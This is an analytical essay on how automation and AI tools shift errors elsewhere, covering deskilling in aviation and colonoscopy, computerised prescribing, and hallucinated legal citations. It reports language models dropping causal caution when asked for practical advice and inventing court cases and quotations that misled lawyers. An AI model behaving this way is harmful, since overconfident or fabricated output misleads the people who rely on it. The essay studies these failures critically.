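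Language models do not reliably express doubt when people need it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. When the request was academic, the models were cautious about causation in at least 91.7 percent of trials. When it was for practical advice, they were cautious in 6.7 to 18.3 percent. Asking the models afterward to reconsider the causal relationship restored their caution in 71.4 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. A designer could build that request into a tool, but Okumura did not test whether users would then make better decisions. A caveat on every answer would not help them identify the wrong ones.

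Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, provides the clearest evidence of a selective improvement. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other group received neither the reward nor the feedback.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's right answers, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
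| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given rewards and feedback became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and when the chatbot was wrong, they did much worse than they could alone.

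The experiment did not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone, paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one. People asked for advice less often and gave somewhat more correct answers, but with AI available they were still right only 14 to 17 percent of the time. Using the advice less was bound to help because nearly all of it was wrong in those experiments, but using a good tool less could make people's answers worse.

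Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a puzzle experiment. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan she cleared contained a cancer, and an official who refuses a claim may never learn that the refusal was wrong. A hospital could provide some feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes in with new ones, including cases that the tool got wrong. The hospital could also use these cases to measure how often its doctors accept bad advice, but the doctors would spend time on cases that no longer need a diagnosis.

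## Lost skill and the hard cases left to people

People may accept a tool's wrong answer in a single case, but after months of use they may also become less able to do the task without it. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called deskilling. It postpones errors, because the tool prevents mistakes today but its user makes more of them when it breaks down or meets a case it can't handle.

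### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that automation meant to eliminate the problems of relying on a human operator may expand them instead.

She began with designers, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him from the system. Designers make errors too, and she called these a major source of operating problems. She had no figures. People who had collected some were reluctant to publish them, because operators report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

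Designers also leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. A computer might run normal production, for instance, while people handle start-up and emergencies. The leftover tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them. These tasks tend to be hard, and they get harder once operators no longer do the easy work that kept them familiar with the plant.

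One leftover task is monitoring. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. He can only decide whether they look acceptable, using the judgement the company had considered inadequate.

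The other task left to operators is taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and struggle to recall how the plant behaves. He also lacks a current picture of the plant's state, which manual operators built up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

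Her remedies depend on how quickly a process can go wrong and whether anyone can stop it. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its crew needs well-practised responses that buy time to think.

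To keep skills alive, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because it gives operators the least practice. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

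Bainbridge explains how automation can create new errors but does not compare how many it creates with how many it prevents. She did not claim that automated plants had more accidents than manual ones, so her argument supports the weak thesis, that fixes have neglected drawbacks, but does not settle the strong one.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in July 2012.

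The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots in the cockpit. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected at 2:10 a.m. Universal Time. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers could no longer tell which reading was right. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the aircraft up.

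The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its attitude and engine power nearly constant. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He applied full power but kept pulling back, although he needed to lower the nose to recover. Valid airspeed readings had returned within about a minute of the first failure, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall.

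The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not been following the flight, and the instruments showed a high nose, high power and a rapid descent, a combination he had probably never seen. The stall warning had also become misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it resumed when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

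Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The automation handled the easy part of the flight, then left the crew with a confusing problem without warning. Its failure was also less obvious than she recommended, because the crew got an alarm for the disconnection but no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed.

"Lost skill" is only partly accurate, because the co-pilots had never properly learned the skill they needed. The investigators found that neither had received training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Airline pilots usually fly by hand around take-off and landing and leave the cruise to the autopilot, so more hand-flying near the ground might not have taught the co-pilots what they needed.

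The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and none of the aircraft had crashed. Many of those crews had not followed the official procedure either, but they had kept the aircraft close to its original path. The bureau recommended that pilots regularly practice manual handling, including stalls at high altitude. Bainbridge had made a similar suggestion 26 years before the crash.

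### Accident rates in more automated aircraft

Airbus sorts passenger jets into four generations. The first had simple autopilots, the second had more capable ones, and the third added electronic displays and computers that manage the route. In the fourth, which includes the A330, computers interpret the pilot's commands and normally prevent manoeuvres that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen with each generation. By Boeing's figures, the 707 and the DC-8, which entered service around 1960, had roughly four fatal crashes per million departures. The A320 family, the first of the fourth generation, has had roughly 0.1.

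Automation did not cause all of this fall. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control, pilot training and the ground-proximity warnings described earlier also improved. But the figures still limit how much harm deskilling can have done, because the remaining 0.1 crashes per million departures include any it caused. If automation accounts for only a tenth of the net fall of 3.9, or 0.39, and caused every remaining crash, then it added 0.1 crashes per million departures and removed 0.49, a displacement ratio of about 0.2. The true ratio is probably lower, since automation did not cause every remaining crash.

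Comparing third- and fourth-generation jets over the same years rules out some of the other explanations, because both use the same airports and air traffic control. Airbus reports a markedly lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents for the fourth generation, though it has an interest in that conclusion, and airlines that buy newer jets may also train their crews better. Newer designs are also not always safer, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed. Still, correcting for hidden bias would make the overall trend support the strong thesis only if the bias were very large. Air France 447 shows that automation can leave crews unprepared, but the accident rates suggest that it has prevented many more crashes than it has caused.

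### What AI adds to a colonoscopy

The best measurements of deskilling with a current AI tool come from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the colon and, while withdrawing it, looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals record these results routinely, so researchers can compare the same doctors with and without AI.

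*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the detection rate by 20 percent in relative terms and cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55 percent. Most of the extra finds were tiny. Doctors using AI also removed 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, so the tool created some unnecessary work.

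Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that a larger meta-analysis, of 44 trials, found detection rates of 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. Detection of advanced growths, which matter most, rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 percent of patients. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software because it was very uncertain about the effect on cancer cases and deaths.

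Results outside trials have been weaker. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,604 routine examinations at a Chinese hospital. Doctors found adenomas in 27.3 percent of patients before the hospital adopted AI and 29.5 percent afterwards, with no change in advanced adenomas. A unit at Stanford, where Zhou works, tested the software for three months, found no significant improvement, and stopped using it.

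### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how doctors perform without AI once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

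Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 percent. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

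Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use made the doctors less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. If they kept this habit on days without AI, they would miss more.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than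 a third of cases. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. This could partly be chance, because a more ordinary period is likely to follow an unusually good three months.

Another reason for doubt is that even when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, although the difference could have been chance. Inattention on AI-free days wouldn't explain a fall in examinations done with AI, but a change in patients or workload could explain both falls.

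The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not include clinics that never adopted AI for comparison. Budzyń and two co-authors published a reply to letters about the study alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In the reply, they called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

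If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, many randomised trials overstate the software's benefit, because their comparison groups consist of patients whose doctors use AI on other patients. Zhou considers this hard to establish without checking whether the doctors treating each trial's comparison group had also been using AI.

### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp measuring 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require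 a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' final rate of 36.3 percent was higher than their starting rate largely because the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase, when three of the seven did only 56 between them. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained.

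The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a modest fall in the odds of finding a polyp would fit both. For experienced doctors in Norway, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in those odds to a 12 percent rise. The Polish estimate ranges from an 11 percent fall to a 47 percent fall.

The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where a decline in attention might show up first. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

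The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors' phases spanned about two years, during which they would normally have improved. That improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates did not change significantly. Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller loss while doctors are using the tool.

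### Learning with AI

Trainees may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors risk losing. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that trainees could come to depend on the AI software, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. No colonoscopy study has tested this directly, but experiments in schools and programming have tested similar worries.

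In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, so the hints prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

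Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar problem among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. They finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could have been due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

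AI can also teach well. In a 2025 experiment by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a class with active exercises, and in less time. The researchers tested them straight after the lesson, so the result does not show how much they remembered later. Together, the experiments suggest that learning suffers when AI does the work that students need to practise, but they provide less evidence about people who already have a skill.

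Zhou mentions a preprint, often cited as evidence of deskilling, in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. This is weak evidence of lost ability, since we would expect someone who hands over part of a task to think less about it at the time.

### When a lost skill matters

van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can spend more attention on exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding what to remove. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

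Losing a tool matters most when the work cannot wait. If a clinic's software fails, it can postpone most colonoscopies, but a crew whose autopilot disconnects must fly the aircraft at once. How often people work without the tool matters too. Suppose the fall in unaided detection at the Polish centres is real, and that AI raises detection by 20 percent, from the original 28.4 percent to about 34 percent. If a clinic works without AI in 20 of every 1,000 examinations, it finds adenomas in about 56 more patients because of the software and misses them in about one more because of lost skill. If it works without AI in half of its examinations, the two effects roughly cancel. But if detection with AI is only 25.3 percent, as it was at the Polish centres, the clinic does worse than before however often it uses the software.

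A misleading tool is a more persistent problem, because the user needs the skill even when the tool seems to be working. In a letter published with van de Sande's, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current software does not warn doctors when they have failed to expose part of the colon or are withdrawing the camera too fast. It can mark only what the camera shows. A doctor who waits for the marks may miss growths that the software also misses, with no breakdown to alert her. Programmers face the same difficulty when an assistant writes faulty code, and the quiz results suggest that finding such faults is the skill they learn least well with its help.

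Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. On the assumptions above, if doctors practiced on real patients by doing a tenth of examinations without AI, they would find adenomas in about 6 fewer patients per 1,000, even if they had lost no skill. Practice on simulated cases avoids these missed adenomas, though it may not show whether a doctor's attention slips during a long day at the clinic.

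Some skills can be lost without much harm. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, but another calculator is nearly always available, and anyone can check its answer by multiplying. But whether a skill is safe to lose can change. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigating by the stars once satellite positioning became reliable, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites or jam their signals.

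## Errors that come from the tool's own design

A new tool can cause mistakes on its first day, whereas loss of skill takes months or years. A doctor who picks drugs from a list on a screen cannot write a name illegibly, but she can click on the line above the one she wanted. Bainbridge had no figures for designers' errors, but many hospitals have since collected some by counting what went wrong after they replaced handwritten prescriptions with computers.

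### Computerised prescribing

When a doctor writes a drug order by hand, someone takes it to the pharmacy, where the pharmacist may misread the drug's name, mistake 1.0 milligram for 10, or be unable to tell who signed. A computerised order is legible, reaches the pharmacy at once and can trigger a warning if the patient is allergic to the drug.

Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, counted serious medication errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient. After doctors at a large hospital began ordering by computer, these errors fell by 55 percent, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Most of the drop was in near misses, errors that could have injured a patient but didn't, which fell from 5.99 to 0.98. Errors that injured someone fell only from 4.69 to 3.88, a drop that could have been chance. PSNet,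 a US government patient safety site, summarises a study of children in hospital with a similar result. Fewer serious errors reached the children, but injuries did not fall, and neither did dosing errors, the most common kind in children.

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, looked for medication errors that the computer made more likely. They interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital and surveyed 261 junior doctors. The hospital's system, TDS, descended from the one at El Camino that the Office of Technology Assessment had studied in 1977. The researchers identified 22 types of risk.

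One error arose because the ordering screen listed drugs in the sizes the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram tablets, the screen showed 10, and some doctors ordered 10. In the previous three months, 73 percent of the doctors had used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug.

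Changing a dose was also risky, because a new order did not cancel the old one and a patient could receive both. Doctors could need 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, and about half of them had cancelled a drug hours late because the information was scattered. Patients' names appeared in small type, in alphabetical order, and were missing from some screens. Fifty-five percent of doctors had had trouble telling whose drugs they were ordering.

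The computer also disrupted a safeguard that relied on paper charts. Approval for an antibiotic ran out after three days, so staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. Doctors missed the sticker because they now mainly used the electronic chart, and 83 percent of them had seen a patient go without an antibiotic because of a late renewal. In all these examples the software worked as its programmers intended.

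Defenders of computerised prescribing quickly objected that Koppel's team had studied a system from the late 1960s at a single hospital that no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). The survey also asked about risks rather than injuries, and Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compare the computer with paper. But newer systems produced some of the same mistakes. Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use* describes a review of 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites. The ordering system was involved in 51.9 percent of the reports, and duplicate orders and wrong doses were among the most common errors. That percentage does not show whether errors rose overall, because the computer will be involved in most mistakes wherever doctors order everything by computer.

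A 2014 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, is a better guide to the net effect. It pooled 16 studies and found that hospitals using computers had 46 percent as many medication errors as hospitals using paper (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 60 percent). Six of the studies also counted preventable injuries from drugs, which fell by about the same proportion.

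These results set an upper limit on the displacement ratio. Suppose doctors made 100 errors on paper and make 46 by computer. If all 46 are new, the computer removed all 100 old errors and the ratio is 46/100, or 0.46. If some of the 46 are old errors, the ratio is lower. Koppel's long list of new errors is therefore compatible with a large net gain. But the limit applies only to errors that researchers counted, and an order for the wrong patient is easy to miss if the drug and dose look normal. Thirteen of the 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons, and the review excluded children.

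### One system in several children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial ordering system across the whole hospital in six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) expected to find that it saved lives. They studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred for specialised care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died, about 21 more than at the earlier rate. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (95 percent confidence interval, 1.94 to 5.55).

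Other children's hospitals bought the same product and did not see this rise. Del Beccaro's team studied the intensive care unit at Seattle Children's Hospital, and Longhurst's team studied every ward of the Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford. A fourth comparison is an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh that installed a different system.

| Hospital | Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after |
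|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.46% |
| Stanford | All children in the hospital | 1.01% | 0.72% |
| Riyadh | Patients aged 12 and over in intensive care | 23.4% | 20.8% |

The differences in Seattle and Riyadh could have been due to chance. At Stanford, the adjusted fall was 20 percent (confidence interval 0.8 to 40 percent), and Stanford Medicine (2010) noted that other improvements in care at the hospital may have contributed to it.

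Delay is the most likely explanation for the Pittsburgh result. Carcillo, a co-author of the study, told a trade newsletter that writing an order by hand took seconds but that the computer required 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care (*Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*, 2006). While a pharmacist had a child's record open, doctors could not add another order. Nurses had previously taken urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bedside, but now they had to wait for an order to go through the system. Longhurst adds another cause in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013): doctors had been able to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system would not accept them until the child arrived.

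Seattle's managers discussed these problems with Pittsburgh's before installing the system. Seattle prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors needed fewer steps, kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006, *Computerized provider order entry implementation*). Stanford customised the software heavily and tracked 32 measures, including deaths. The Riyadh unit spent a year preparing, and after the launch it reduced complicated intravenous orders to a single step (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011, *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome*).

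Longhurst concluded that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". He had led Stanford's project, so the conclusion reflects well on him, but he had some outside evidence. A study of more than 60 hospitals had found that their ordering systems differed widely in how many medication errors they prevented, and that the best results came from several vendors' systems. Still, software and implementation are harder to separate than his remark implies. The number of clicks and the locked records were part of the software, and Seattle and Stanford did well partly by changing it or working around it.

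No hospital tested any of these explanations separately. The Pittsburgh figures also compare a thirteen-month period with a five-month one that doesn't cover every season, so winter infections, for example, could account for some of the difference. But the case shows how counting only medication errors can miss harm that has moved elsewhere. The system was meant to prevent wrong drugs and doses, and it may have done so even as children died waiting for the right ones. Han and colleagues recommended that hospitals track deaths as well as medication errors.

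### Alert fatigue

Ordering systems warn doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unnecessary warnings stop paying attention to the necessary ones too.

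Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. In a 2014 study of outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about half of roughly 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. For instance, if a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble, her doctor is right to renew both.

Unnecessary alerts are common because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders and 50 of them are dangerous. A sensitive system flags 45 of the 50, but also flags 500 harmless ones, so only about one alert in twelve is right. If doctors get used to this and override nine alerts in ten without reading them, they stop four or five dangerous orders. Suppose the designer then makes the system stricter about what it flags, so that it catches 35 dangerous orders and 65 harmless ones. If doctors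 take the rarer alerts more seriously and heed half of them, they stop 17 or 18 dangerous orders. The stricter system prevents more harm even though it flags fewer dangerous orders. A designer may still hesitate to make the change, because an injury is easier to trace to her decision when the system gave no alert than when a doctor ignored the alert after seeing too many needless ones.

The timing of warnings also matters. At Koppel's hospital, allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, so acting on one meant cancelling the order and starting again. Doctors said that they scrolled past the warnings quickly, that some of the allergy information was false, and that the late warnings encouraged them to leave the check to the pharmacists. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4 percent. A feature meant to help doctors catch their own errors had moved that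 work to pharmacists, and the hospital still had to pay for it.

The same doctor can show both alert fatigue, in which she ignores the tool, and automation bias, in which she follows it. She may click through each warning she sees and still assume that an order is safe when no warning appears.

### The 737 MAX

A doctor can override an alert, but the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the aircraft's tail without any input from the pilots. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose easier to pull up as the aircraft neared a stall. A pilot might therefore pull too far. To prevent this, Boeing added the software, called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle.

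The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, the active sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up with a switch, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They corrected it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and 157 people died.

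Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the tail moving by itself, a fault they already trained for, and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The crews who died also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. According to a 2020 congressional report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

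The Lion Air pilots also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing had cited the military tanker's record to regulators, but the tanker's version of MCAS compared two sensors, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

MCAS was designed to guard against pilot error, but it introduced an engineering error. A pilot who pulls too hard can notice the mistake from the instruments, the feel of the aircraft, or a colleague in the next seat. The engineers made their mistake years earlier, when they guessed how pilots would react to a failure that they had not fully simulated. The displacement ratio was almost certainly above 1, since airliners seldom have the kind of stall MCAS was meant to prevent, and the MAX had two fatal crashes in under two years of service. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time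 the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilot.

### Court cases that never existed

Language models have led lawyers to cite cases that do not exist, an error that ordinary research rarely produced. A lawyer who searches a law library may misread a case or miss a later ruling that overturned it, but any case she finds there is real. A language model generates text from patterns in its training data. Because legal citations follow a strict format, it can produce plausible names, a volume and a page number for a case that no court decided.

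Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 712 that December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases later that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

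These counts are not error rates. Charlotin does not try to track every fake citation, so the counts omit those that no judge noticed. Nobody knows how many people used a language model and cited only real cases. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from judges who have learned to look for fake citations.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60 percent of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Without AI, some of them might have filed a weaker argument or none at all, but no one has measured this benefit. Of 3,609 errors in the analysis, 53 percent were invented cases, 26 percent were false descriptions of real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. The true share of false descriptions is probably higher, because a judge must read the cited case to notice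 one.

Courts have imposed penalties ranging from warnings to suspension, and fines in the database total more than $1.15 million. One of the harshest penalties came in a New York trademark case, described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, he filed a response with another false citation. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

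Legal publishers sell tools that search a collection of real cases and then have a language model write an answer from the results. These tools still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers, depending on the product. Magesh's team counted an answer as an error if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it. They ran their tests in 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the versions lawyers use now.

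Magesh's study lacked a necessary comparison with lawyers working without AI. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published one in October 2025. On about 200 research questions, three legal tools and ChatGPT each answered accurately roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for lawyers without AI. None of the legal tools came from the largest publishers. If the result holds more widely, the tools make fewer errors than lawyers do, although some of their errors are ones lawyers would not make.

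A tool that searches real cases before it answers is probably less likely to invent a case and more likely to cite a real one for something it does not say. A miscited case is harder to catch than an invented one, because somebody has to read the judgment rather than just look up the name.

### Finding and correcting such errors

Many human errors are easy to recognize, but errors made with a tool can look like correct work. A pharmacist who can't read a prescription calls the doctor, but a wrong drug chosen from a list is printed as clearly as the right one. Invented citations also look neat, often neater than those a lawyer writes in a hurry. Sometimes the tool leaves a trace. In another New York case, a judge found that a brief still contained a line offering a "more coherent version of the text" (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Three Strikes And You’re Out*).

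Errors are easier to catch when an independent record exists and someone has a reason to consult it. A citation can be looked up in seconds, and Charlotin now offers software that does this automatically (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The three rounds of AI review in the trademark case missed what a simple search would have found. Opposing lawyers are also eager to find fake cases. But when a company's lawyer writes private advice with a language model, no opponent reads it, so an invented case may never be found. A wrong dose is harder to catch than a fake citation, because the pharmacist has to know the patient's condition to recognise it.

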